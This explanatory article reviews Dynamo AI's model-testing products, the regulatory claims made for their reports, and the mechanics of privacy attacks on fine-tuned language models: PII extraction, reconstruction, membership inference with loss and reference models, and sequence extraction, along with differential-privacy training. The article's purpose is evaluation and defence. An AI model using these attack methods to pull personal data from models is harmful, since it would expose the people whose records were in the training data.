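# Dynamo AI's DynamoEval and DynamoEnhance: testing language models for data leakage, hallucination and jailbreaks

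## The company, its products and the compliance claims for their reports

Dynamo AI is a San Francisco company that sells software for testing and controlling language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its main target customers are banks, insurers and other regulated organisations. Its DynamoEval product attacks a model before launch, scores the result and produces a report on each test. DynamoEnhance retrains a model so that it reveals less of its training data, and DynamoGuard filters a running model's inputs and outputs. The company presents DynamoEval's reports as evidence for auditors and regulators. Their value as evidence depends on how well the tests work and on what the law requires, and most of the public information about the tests comes from Dynamo AI.

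### From federated learning to model testing

Vaikkunth Mugunthan and Christian Lau, who both completed doctorates at MIT in 2022 according to MIT News, founded the company as DynamoFL. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that backed them, gives the founding year as 2021 in its directory entry, *Dynamo AI*. Mugunthan was studying theoretical privacy at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, when a summer at JPMorgan introduced him to federated learning, which trains a shared model by sending it to each place that holds data, so that the raw records never have to move. He says he found strong demand for it in finance and healthcare in MIT CSAIL's *Dynamo AI*, a friendly profile from an industry programme to which the company belongs. An earlier profile, MIT CSAIL's *DynamoFL* (2022), presented federated learning as an answer to privacy laws and the cost of transferring data.

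Then companies began adopting generative AI, and their worries changed. On 16 April 2024, Mugunthan announced the new name and a wider range of products in *DynamoFL Evolves to Dynamo AI* (2024). He reasoned that private training addresses only part of the problem, because a company also has to find out how its model fails, repair it, and monitor it in use. The legal entity kept its old name, and GleanMark's trademark record, *DYNAMO AI Trademark*, still lists DynamoFL, Inc. as the brand's owner.

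The three products are used at different stages of a model's life. Suppose a bank has adapted a language model to its own records. DynamoEval, which had more than 20 tests for privacy, security and hallucination (false or unsupported output) in 2024, might find that the model repeats customers' details. The bank could then retrain the model with DynamoEnhance. *Unlock Differential Privacy for >7B Parameter LLMs with DynamoEnhance* (Zemour, 2024) describes that product's main method, differential privacy, which adds statistical noise during training to limit what the model can retain about any one record. The bank would retest the model and, after launch, use DynamoGuard to screen live traffic.

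Dynamo AI seems to have stopped promoting the middle step, DynamoEnhance, by name, but its public pages don't make clear whether customers can still get it on request. In August 2026 the company's documentation, *Getting Started with DynamoAI*, covered DynamoEval, DynamoGuard and a newer product called AgentWarden, but didn't mention DynamoEnhance. The company's June 2026 home page, *Manage AI Risk. Productionize Use Cases at Scale*, presented DynamoEval for use before launch and DynamoGuard for use after. Carahsoft, a reseller to government agencies, offered the same two products in December 2025 in *Dynamo AI Solutions for the Public Sector*. The software directory G2 still listed DynamoEnhance in June 2026, and a trademark the company registered in March 2026 covers "privacy-preserving fine tuning". Both are weak evidence that the product is still sold, because directories can be out of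 date and the company applied for the trademark in August 2024.

Dynamo AI's newer business is in AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The company designed AgentWarden to look for dangerous combinations of tools, such as those that let an agent read outside content, open private files and send messages out. Lau has shifted his public argument in the same direction, saying in a statement published by Dynamo AI that security "cannot stop at model safety" and needs controls on what systems do while they run.

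### Memorisation and how to read the scores

Few companies train a language model from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own, such as transcripts of customer support calls, so that it handles their products and their customers' questions better.

A language model learns to predict the next word of its training text. It mostly picks up general patterns, but it can also store particular passages closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Sun (2024), in *Testing LLMs for Data Leakage Vulnerabilities with DynamoEval*, gave an example with Llama 2 13B, an openly available model. Given the first 22 words of a paragraph from the first Harry Potter novel, the model continued with 40 words that matched the book. Reproducing a published novel does not harm anyone's privacy, but a fine-tuning dataset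 may hold names, contract values and account details. Dynamo AI has recovered such material from a model it had fine-tuned on Enron Corporation emails.

Several of DynamoEval's metrics describe a classifier, a procedure that sorts items into two groups. In membership inference, for example, an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data. The attack gives each record a score, and the attacker labels every record above a cut-off as a member. The true positive rate is the share of real members that get this label, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that get it.

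Take eight records, far fewer than a real test would use. Four were in the training data and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Four were not, and score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The rates depend on where the attacker puts the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 25% |
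| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 100% | 50% |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. More simply, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The eight records make 16 pairs of a member and a non-member, and the member scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

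In a walkthrough of its privacy tests, Dynamo AI obtained an AUC of 0.77 and called it a significant vulnerability. This means the attack ranks a member above a non-member about three times in four. But the AUC averages over all cut-offs, and an attacker needs only one that works well. In the table, the strictest cut-off identifies half the members with no false positives. DynamoEval therefore also reports the true positive rate at three low false positive rates.

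### What goes into a report

To run a privacy test, a customer uploads the model and its fine-tuning dataset, then picks an attack and its settings. DynamoEval produces a PDF for every test, according to Dynamo AI's product page, *Security and Compliance Evaluations for Enterprise Generative and Agentic AI Systems*. In the walkthrough, the PDF covers the attack method, the results and suggestions for improving the model. An online view adds the prompts and the model's responses, with any extracted personal data marked, so a reviewer can examine individual leaks as well as the total.

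In its documentation, Dynamo AI promises papers "needed for regulatory and risk audits". On its page for financial firms, it offers evidence for choosing, validating, approving and later overseeing a model, to be shared among engineers, security staff, compliance officers and auditors. A page of suggested improvements is useful to an engineer who wants to know what to fix, but it doesn't much help an auditor judge whether the test was adequate.

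Kim (2024), in *Tackling the Explainability Gap in RAG Hallucination Evals*, reports that customers who had tried free testing tools still didn't know what score was good enough for launch, or how to explain their testing and the remaining risk to a regulator. For hallucination tests, Dynamo AI addresses this by putting a plain good or bad label beside each numerical score, which makes a report easier to read. But Dynamo AI's own software sets the line between good and bad, and a customer who adopts that line still has to justify it.

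Customers can also "review, adjust, and approve" results before they go further. This is sensible because automatic scoring makes mistakes, but it also means an auditor should ask which results the customer changed and why.

### The compliance claims and the legal texts

Dynamo AI made its most specific legal claim in July 2023. In *FTC Evaluates OpenAI*, Saxena (2023) wrote that frameworks like the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, require companies to test for weaknesses "through rigorous penetration testing and technical evaluations" and to document their protections and vulnerabilities. Penetration testing means attacking one's own system, or hiring someone to do so, to find its weaknesses.

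The footnote for the testing half of the claim cites Article 32 of the GDPR. Among the measures a company should adopt where appropriate to the risk, Article 32(1)(d) lists a process for regularly testing, assessing and evaluating security measures. It does not mention penetration testing. An extraction attack looks like a reasonable way to meet this duty for a language model that has learned from personal data, but the company can choose the method under the law.

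For the documentation half of the claim, the footnote cites a question that the US Federal Trade Commission put to OpenAI during an investigation. That is an odd source for a statement about European law, but the statement is roughly right. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies, and Article 35 requires it to assess high-risk processing before starting it.

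A better European source for tests like DynamoEval's is Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, which the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted in December 2024. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, and the Board said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it, whether by direct extraction or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. The Board listed tests against known attacks, including membership inference and the regurgitation of training data, among the evidence that regulators may weigh. It set no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so a good DynamoEval result could support a claim of anonymity, but no particular AUC or extraction count would prove it.

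The EU's AI Act imposes more detailed duties on a narrower set of systems. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring but generally not customer-service chatbots, must test them against metrics and thresholds that the providers set in advance to suit the system's purpose. They must also keep technical documentation, including dated and signed test reports. A DynamoEval PDF might be part of that documentation, but the provider would still be responsible for the choice of threshold. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, so the date is best checked in the current amended text rather than on a vendor's page. Separate duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

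Elsewhere the company's wording is looser. In its privacy walkthrough it wrote that DynamoEval "addresses regulator requirements for explainable risk assessments", without naming a regulator or a rule. To public-sector buyers, Dynamo AI offers to map controls to three frameworks:

- The AI Risk Management Framework comes from NIST, the US standards agency. It is voluntary, and it organises the work of governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. NIST does not certify products against it.
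- OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, publishes a list of the main risks in applications built on language models. Disclosure of sensitive information is one of them.
- ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

A mapping of this kind connects tests to recognised risks, so a reviewer can see which risks nobody has tested. The reviewer can't tell from it whether a test is good or whether the model did well enough. The same public-sector page carries badges for ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, which concern how the company protects information in its own operations, not whether DynamoEval measures leakage correctly.

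None of these European and American texts sets a pass mark for a language model or recognises a testing vendor, and the Board's list of attacks comes closest to naming a test. *Measuring Privacy Risks*, from the Singapore government agency GovTech, goes further on method. It recommends measuring the percentage of targeted sensitive records that an attack extracts, and simulating membership inference. These methods closely resemble DynamoEval's privacy tests, so the company's choice of tests has some official backing even where its legal claims go further than the law supports.

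### American statements that have lapsed or changed

Dynamo AI's posts from 2023 and 2024 also rely on American statements, some of which have since been withdrawn. Sun cited the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The cited passage concerned copyright recommendations to the president, so it never required companies to test their models.

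Kim quoted a warning from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that a bank could break consumer finance law by using deficient chatbots. The bureau's report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, was still online in July 2026. The bureau described it as research, and it created no new duty. This is the stronger of the two citations because the laws behind the warning apply to a bank whether a person or a chatbot gives the customer a wrong answer.

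The largest change concerns model risk, the bank supervisors' term for the harm that can come from relying on a model's output. Dynamo AI's playbook *The AI Risk Management Imperative*, still online in July 2026, aligns its advice with SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter on how banks should test and document their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that letter on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, withdrew its own version the same day in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

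The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope. The agencies added that failure to follow the guidance will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, although they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. They expect each bank's own governance to determine the controls for tools outside the scope. The OCC also said the agencies planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, so the position may change again. For now, a US bank that wants a DynamoEval report on its chatbot can't cite the guidance as the reason. It can still apply its principles, and many banks probably will, since their validation teams have worked that way for 15 years.

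The playbook also cites British and Singaporean guidance, including a Bank of England principle that documentation should let an independent expert understand how a model operates. A PDF of attack results would supply part of that documentation, but it would contain little about how the model was built or why the bank chose it.

### One vendor for the test, the remedy and the report

After reporting the AUC of 0.77, Dynamo AI's walkthrough recommends differential privacy, careful removal of personal data, and DynamoGuard. Sun's post on data extraction likewise ends by listing DynamoGuard and DynamoEnhance among the countermeasures. These remedies are reasonable, and independent researchers also study them. But a vendor that both designs the test and sells the remedy gains from a bad score before the sale and a good score afterwards. This doesn't show that any result is wrong, but it means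 a reader of the report can't treat the vendor's involvement as an outside check.

The US bank agencies' guidance does not cover generative AI, but it is a fair standard to apply here. The agencies want "effective challenge" from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to force a change, and they want banks' own staff or outsiders to validate vendor products. They also wrote that the quality of a validation depends more on its rigour than on organisational structure. By that standard, a bank could use DynamoEval and still get a credible result, provided someone outside Dynamo AI examined the test settings, read a sample of the outputs and repeated the important findings with another tool.

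Dynamo AI has a reasonable case for combining testing, repair and deployment. Mugunthan argued in 2024 that customers needed all three in one process that they could audit and explain to regulators. The company makes a similar pitch on its financial services page, which describes a system that takes a policy written in plain language by the compliance team, tests it, enforces it and records which version applied to each decision. Dynamo AI's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, stressed the value of consistent controls across different AI systems. Running the same test before and after retraining makes the two scores comparable. If the customer switched tools in between, they would not know whether the retraining or the new tool had changed the score. However, if the test cannot detect a problem,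 reusing it will miss that problem both times.

In the same consultation response, Dynamo AI called independence in technical controls critical, apparently referring to dependence on a single AI supplier. Lau told a US House subcommittee in September 2025 that Congress should support independent providers of AI evaluations and guardrails (Dynamo AI, 2025). Dynamo AI is independent of the large commercial models that its customers deploy, since it does not make them and has no obvious reason to rate them favourably. It is less independent of the remedies for the problems its tests find, because it sells those too.

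Testimony from someone who had relied on one of the reports would help show how useful they are. Saxena wrote in 2023 that major Fortune 500 companies used Dynamo AI to produce the documentation they needed, but named none. The home page quotes people at Experian, Lenovo and Intel praising the partnership, the safeguards and DynamoGuard's ability to block leaks, but none of them describes giving a DynamoEval report to an auditor or regulator, or what came of it. Lau also mentioned the company's part in regulatory sandboxes in Singapore, where firms try out new technology under a regulator's supervision. A published account of one of those trials would be the most natural place to look for a regulator's opinion of the reports.

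## Tests for personal data leaking from a fine-tuned model

Dynamo AI's documentation describes five privacy tests for DynamoEval. Each simulates an attacker, and the tests differ mainly in what the attacker already knows about the fine-tuning data.

| Test | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker tries to learn |
|---|---|---|
| PII extraction | Access to the model only | Any PII from the training data |
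| PII reconstruction | A training sentence with its PII blanked out | The missing PII |
| PII inference | The same sentence, plus a list of candidates | Which candidate is correct |
| Membership inference | A complete record | Whether the record was in the training data |
| Sequence extraction | The opening words of a passage | The rest of the passage |

The three PII attacks come from *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tried them on versions of GPT-2, a small and now old language model, that they had fine-tuned on European court cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. Dynamo AI says it "productionized" these attacks, so the published results are a useful standard to compare DynamoEval's numbers against.

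An attacker's success depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. In the court cases, extraction from GPT-2 Large recovered 23% of the PII in the training data. Reconstruction filled in 18% of the blanked-out names. Inference, in which the attacker chose from 100 candidates, succeeded 70% of the time, against 1% for guessing. A company worried about someone who has seen its redacted files would therefore learn more from the inference test than from the extraction test.

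To test reconstruction, Lukas and colleagues sampled 64 continuations of the words before the blank and collected the names that came up. They then put each name in the blank and kept the one that made the full sentence most probable. On the Enron data, the method chose the right name about 70% of the time when it was among the candidates, but often it never came up. *R.R.* (2025) puts the accuracy of this and earlier methods below 10% and proposes a stronger one.

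### How PII extraction works

The extraction test sends the model blank or generated prompts, about 1,024 by default. Software called a recogniser tags names, dates, email addresses and similar items in the replies. DynamoEval then compares the tagged items with the PII in the fine-tuning dataset.

If T is the set of PII items in the training data and E is the set that the model emitted, the two main scores are:

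- precision = |T ∩ E| / |E|, the share of emitted items that are in the training data
- recall = |T ∩ E| / |T|, the share of the training data's items that the model emitted

Precision matters to an attacker, who can't see the training data and has to decide which items to believe, but the company that owns the data cares more about recall.

Dynamo AI's *Evaluation Tests*, a reference page for programmers, includes a sample result:

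| Type of PII | In the dataset | Emitted by the model | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 518 | 568 | 57 |
| Organisations | 1,848 | 112 | 6 |
| People | 922 | 721 | 6 |
| Usernames | 1,130 | 1,120 | 0 |
| Email addresses | 494 | 424 | 0 |
| Total | 4,912 | 2,945 | 69 |

Precision is 69/2,945, or 2.3%, and recall is 69/4,912, or 1.4%. But 57 of the 69 matches are dates. Without dates, 12 matches remain, and precision falls to 0.5% and recall to 0.3%. The model also produced 424 email addresses, none of which was in the dataset, so it had apparently learned the format of an email address.

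The sample seems to date from November 2023, judging by a timestamp in a file name. The functions on the same page now create only jailbreak and compliance tests, so a buyer should confirm which privacy tests the current version runs.

Dates are weak evidence of memorisation because any model writes them. Dynamo AI's PII classes include words such as "Today" and "Spanish", which a model can produce without having seen the customer's data. In the totals, a match on one of these words counts as much as a match on a person's name. A reader can judge the results better by looking first at the counts for each type of PII, and then at the matched items.

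Lukas and colleagues dealt with this problem by querying the public model, which had not seen the private data, 50,000 times and excluding every PII item it emitted. This baseline can hide a real leak about a private person who shares a name with a celebrity. The sample result shows no such baseline, and without one nobody can tell how many of the 69 matches came from fine-tuning.

### What changes the extraction score

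Recall depends on how many queries the tester sends. Lukas and colleagues sent 15,000 queries to each model, about 15 times DynamoEval's default, and collected around 4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). On the court cases, recall kept rising as they sampled more text, reaching 23%. Precision fell from 50% at 500,000 tokens to 30% at 4 million, because the items a model produces most readily are also the most likely to be real. *PII-Scope* (2024) likewise cites evidence that more queries extract more training data.

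This makes a recall of 1.4% hard to interpret without knowing how many queries produced it. Cost wouldn't have stopped an attacker from sending more. Lukas and colleagues quoted prices of $0.40 to $60 per million tokens, so 4 million tokens would have cost between $1.60 and $240.

The result also depends on the recogniser, because any item it misses in the training data is counted neither as a leak nor in the total. Lukas and colleagues cite recognisers that found 97% of names in clinical records but only 80% of care unit numbers. Customers can add their own patterns to DynamoEval for items such as account numbers, but a loose pattern will also match text that isn't personal data. The walkthrough's pattern for usernames accepts any letters followed by an underscore and more letters or digits, so it would match "file_name".

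In the GPT-2 experiments, PII that appeared twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often. A model trained on a dataset full of email signatures will therefore probably score worse than one trained on a dataset in which each name appears once, even if the company trained both the same way.

### The Enron experiment of 2023

Dynamo AI's best-known extraction result is from July 2023. The company's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 Curie, an OpenAI model of that period, on the Enron emails. According to Saxena, they sent it fewer than 2,000 prompts of blank strings and random words from the internet, and recovered 257 unique PII values from the training data. These included executives' names, the names of Fortune 500 companies and private contract values. The result is striking because the prompts were so crude and the model had been trained to classify emails, not to write them.

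The post does not mention the most important control, which is running the same prompts on the model before fine-tuning. A US energy regulator had made the Enron emails public during an investigation that began in 2002, and researchers have used them widely since. GPT-3's training data may well have included some of them before Dynamo AI fine-tuned it, and would certainly have included the names of large companies. Without the control, 257 is an upper limit on the number of values those prompts extracted because of fine-tuning, and the true number could be much lower.

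The post also gives no total for the PII the model emitted or the PII in the dataset, so a reader can't calculate precision or recall. Saxena promised a paper with the full experiments "soon". If it was published, it may include the missing control and totals.

The general finding remains plausible, because Lukas and colleagues did subtract a baseline and still found leakage from the same emails. On Enron, their GPT-2 models reached a recall of 6% to 7% and a precision of 27% to 35%.

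### Membership inference and the AUC of 0.77

Membership inference usually relies on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the text. For a record of n tokens, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual token after reading the ones before it. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the simplest attack labels a record a member if its loss falls below a cut-off.

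DynamoEval builds a classifier on this signal and plots the losses of the training and test records. The test cannot run on closed models available only through an API, presumably because it needs the probability of every token in a given text. This limits the test's usefulness, since many companies fine-tune such models.

Dynamo AI interpreted the AUC of 0.77 in its walkthrough to mean that the attacker could tell members from non-members "with a high success rate". The score shows that members tended to have lower losses, but not that an attacker could identify any particular record with confidence.

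Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, demonstrated the difference on an image classifier. The loss attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it should have been surest of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members at all. It recognised non-members well, because the images with the highest losses were almost never in the training set.

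An average can also hide a serious leak. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else. The attack's AUC would be barely above 0.5, although the people in that 0.1% would have lost their privacy completely. Dynamo AI cites this work as its reason for including true positive rates at three low false positive rates in DynamoEval, which can reveal such leaks. Dynamo AI's walkthrough interprets only the AUC, but a reader of a report should look at the three rates first.

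Even when an attack has a good true positive rate, the share of its flags that are correct depends on how many of the candidate records are members. Suppose an attack correctly flags 5% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. If half of 10,000 candidate records are members, 250 of its 300 flags are correct. If only 100 are members, about 104 records are flagged and 5 of those flags are correct.

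### Stronger attacks with reference models

Loss is a noisy sign of whether a model was trained on a text. Some text, such as a standard apology to a customer, has a low loss either way because it is easy to predict. Stronger attacks correct for this by comparing the model's loss on the text with that of other models.

Carlini and colleagues' method, LiRA, trains many reference models, some with the record in question and some without it. It estimates the spread of losses on that record in each group, then checks which group the target model's loss fits better. At low false positive rates, LiRA identified ten times as many training records as earlier attacks. However, it requires a lot of computing, since each reference model takes about as much to train as the original and the attack may need hundreds of them.

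In *The Tail Tells All*, Dodd, Krčo and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of attack on five GPT-2 models that they trained on web text. The plain loss attack had an AUC of about 0.52 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. LiRA, with 256 reference models, still identified up to roughly 10% of members at a very low false positive rate. An AUC near 0.5 from a loss-based attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

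Still, the loss AUC takes little compute to calculate, and models that scored higher on it were also more vulnerable to LiRA. In a later version of the work, *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, the loss AUC predicted LiRA's true positive rate to within about one percentage point. The result comes from five models that the researchers trained from scratch, so it would need to be repeated on fine-tuned ones. If it holds, a company could use a loss test to compare versions of its own model, but not to measure absolute risk.

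For fine-tuned models, the original model before fine-tuning can serve as a reference that takes less computation. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that runs each record once through both models and trains nothing. On GPT-2 with a dataset of news articles, its detection rate was 82.6% after ordinary fine-tuning but 1.5% after LoRA, a method that freezes most of the model and trains a small number of extra parameters. The walkthrough's code uploads a LoRA model, so a customer's fine-tuning method may affect the score as much as the contents of the data. LoRA does not guarantee safety, since *LoRA-Leak* (2025) also attacks LoRA models and gets better results by calibrating against the original model.

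Another weakness of the simple loss test is that it averages over the whole record. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the signs of membership are concentrated in small parts of a record, so averaging dilutes them. Surprisingly, some of the strongest signs come from tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts worse than the original does.

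It isn't clear how DynamoEval compares with these attacks. Its sample code passes a setting called "base_model" to the membership test, which might mean that it uses the original model as a reference, but the walkthrough doesn't explain the setting. It would be worth asking the company, because the answer affects how reassuring a low score should be. Lukas and colleagues used reference models and obtained an AUC of 0.96 on GPT-2 fine-tuned on court cases.

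Tests using strong attacks may overstate the risk in practice. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found that LiRA was much weaker against models trained with ordinary measures to prevent overfitting. The records it flagged as most vulnerable also changed considerably from one training run to the next. Their evidence comes from images and purchase records and may not apply to language models, but it is a reason to repeat a test before acting on a list of supposedly exposed customers.

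### When the test measures the wrong difference

A membership test needs records that the model did not train on. In DynamoEval, the customer supplies them in a separate test file, and the choice of file can decide the result. For example, a bank might fine-tune on customer emails from 2024 and use emails from 2025 as the non-members. The later emails will mention new products and dates, and a classifier may separate the two groups on those differences alone, producing a high AUC even if the model memorised nothing.

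This mistake has affected much of the research. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point to "blind" methods that don't use the model at all but score far better than published attacks on the same benchmarks. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked several recent benchmarks for text and images and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. Its check is easy to copy. It involves training a simple classifier on features of the records, without using the language model, and measuring how well the classifier separates the two groups.

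An AUC of 0.77 would be very weak evidence of leakage if such a classifier scored 0.75 on the data behind the walkthrough, and much stronger evidence if it scored 0.5. Dynamo AI does not report a check of this kind.

Researchers have started to build cleaner tests. Wang and colleagues compare data a model was trained on before a fixed point in training with data used only after that point, since both come from the same source. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches members and non-members on text quality, period and vocabulary, and adds a deliberately mismatched version to examine how much the mismatch affects the attacks. A company can more simply set aside a random sample of its records before fine-tuning, remove any near-copies of the training records, and use the rest of the sample as non-members.

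### Sequence extraction

The Harry Potter example, in which Llama 2 13B was given 22 words and continued with 40 matching ones, shows sequence extraction. Sequence extraction needs only the model's replies, so unlike membership inference, it also works on commercial models behind an API.

Sun lists several ways of deciding that a reply counts as memorised, including shared three-word sequences, an exact match from the first word, and overall word overlap. Some are stricter than others. Forty consecutive matching words are very unlikely to be coincidence, but two contracts may share many three-word sequences because lawyers reuse the same clauses. The customer can also set the length of the prompt, and a longer prompt makes the rest of the text easier for the model to reproduce. The novel is a fairly easy case because a famous book is likely to appear many times in a model's original training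 data, whereas a customer's letter may appear once.

### What a low score shows

Lukas and colleagues ran two reconstruction attacks on the same GPT-2 Medium model, fine-tuned on the same Enron emails. An older attack, which used only the words before each blanked-out name, recovered 0.67% of the names. Their own attack also used the words after it and recovered 7.26%. Testing with the older attack alone would have underestimated the leak by a factor of about ten. Similarly, a low DynamoEval score shows only that the attacks it ran failed at the settings used, and a better attack might still succeed.

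## Fine-tuning with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, not a test of the finished model. It limits what any attack on the model can achieve, including attacks not yet invented. How tight the limit is depends mainly on epsilon, a number that a DynamoEnhance customer chooses before training.

### The definition

The definition of differential privacy compares two hypothetical training runs, one on a dataset that includes a certain customer's email and one on the same dataset without it. Training involves randomness, so each run could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires the probability of any given result to be nearly the same for both runs. Someone who studies the model can then learn very little about whether the email was in the dataset or what it contained.

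Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At an epsilon of 0.1, including the record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. At 1, it can multiply the probability by up to 2.7, and at 8, by up to 2,981. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. In *DP-SelFT*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) set delta to 1 in 100,000, which they describe as common practice.

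The guarantee does not prevent guesses based on general patterns. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for NIST, gives the example of statistics showing that most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone can then guess that a particular Joe likes them, even if he was never in the data.

### One step of private training

Language models learn by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the software computes a gradient, a list of numbers for how to adjust every parameter so that the model predicts the batch better, and then makes a small adjustment. The private version works as follows:

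1. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
2. Clip it. If its length ‖gᵢ‖ exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C by dividing by max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, then divide by the batch size.
5. Update the model with this noisy average.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

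Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1. An email containing a rare account number might produce a gradient of length 5, which clipping reduces to 1. An ordinary email might produce a gradient of length 0.4, which clipping leaves unchanged. After clipping, no email can shift the sum of the gradients by more than 1, so noise on that scale can hide whether any one email was in the batch.

The simplest way to track the total is to add the epsilons, so ten steps at 0.1 each give 1. Fine-tuning can take a thousand steps, for which this method would give a total too large to be useful. Most software therefore tracks a more precise measure, Rényi differential privacy, and converts it to an epsilon at the end. *DP-Adam-AC* (Yang, 2025) gives formulas in which the total depends on the noise level σ, the number of steps and the share of the dataset in each batch. When a customer sets a target epsilon,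 the software can calculate the noise needed to meet it.

Dynamo AI has described the method inconsistently. On 28 April 2024, Sun wrote that differential privacy "introduces noise to the training data". Two days later Zemour wrote, correctly, that the noise goes into the gradients. This matters because the training files stay unchanged, so anyone who steals them gets the customers' details in full, whatever the value of epsilon.

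### Training large models

Computing a gradient for each example can take much more memory or time than ordinary training, which needs only the combined gradient of the batch. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing 64 of them would take almost 900 gigabytes. The larger version of Nvidia's A100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory. *Zero Redundancy Distributed Learning with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier systems either used huge amounts of memory or ran two to nine times slower than ordinary training.

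A large model may also be too big to fit on one GPU. Opacus, a widely used library for private training, put a full copy of the model on every GPU, so adding GPUs did not make it possible to train a larger model.

Bu and colleagues' system, DP-ZeRO, deals with both problems. It calculates the length of each example's gradient, which is all that clipping requires, without storing the gradient itself. It also uses ZeRO, a technique from the DeepSpeed library, to split the model and its training state across GPUs. The researchers trained models with up to 100 billion parameters on as many as 256 GPUs. On a 26-billion-parameter model, private training ran at over 95% of the speed of ordinary ZeRO. The experiments measured speed and memory, so they did not establish how well a large language model would write after private training.

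DynamoEnhance builds on DP-ZeRO. Zemour describes a toolkit that adds differential privacy to DeepSpeed, resembles popular training libraries and lets users set the target epsilon. In April 2024 the company claimed that the toolkit worked on models above 7 billion parameters and supported Llama-70B. Zemour said earlier methods struggled above about 1.5 billion. That limit is roughly right for training every parameter, but Bu and colleagues mention a 2022 project that privately fine-tuned about 0.1% of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

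DynamoEnhance also supports LoRA. Privately fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA is much easier than privately training all 70 billion parameters, and Zemour doesn't specify which method his Llama-70B claim refers to. His post, Sun's post and the company's privacy walkthrough include no training speeds, accuracy scores or epsilon at which a model remained useful.

It is also worth asking how DynamoEnhance clips gradients. To save memory, Yang clips the combined gradient of a small group of examples. One unusual record can then change the whole group's contribution, so the noise must be scaled to the group's clipping limit. Yang's algorithm scales it to the limit for a single example, which makes the calculated epsilon too low whenever a group has more than one example. Near and Darais compare implementing differential privacy to cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and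 recommend using existing libraries where possible.

### From epsilon to an attacker's success

The definition covers every possible event, including the event that a membership inference attack labels a record as a member. The probability of that event is the attack's true positive rate (TPR) if the record was in the training data, and its false positive rate (FPR) if it was not. Therefore

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

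With a negligible delta, the highest possible true positive rates are:

| Epsilon | At 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR | At 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| 5 | no cap | 15% | 1.5% |
| 8 | no cap | no cap | 30% |

"No cap" means that the formula gives more than 100%, so it rules nothing out. For example, at an epsilon of 8 and a false positive rate of 1%, it gives 2,981%.

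The definition also limits the AUC to e^ε / (1 + e^ε) when applied in both directions, again with a negligible delta. This maximum is 0.73 at an epsilon of 1, 0.95 at 3 and 0.9997 at 8.

In its walkthrough, Dynamo AI reported an AUC of 0.77 and wrote that using a differentially private model "significantly reduces the AUC", but it gave neither the new AUC nor the epsilon. The sample code uploads a 1.3-billion-parameter model named "Sheared LLama DP", so the comparison may come from a much smaller model than those in the April 2024 claims.

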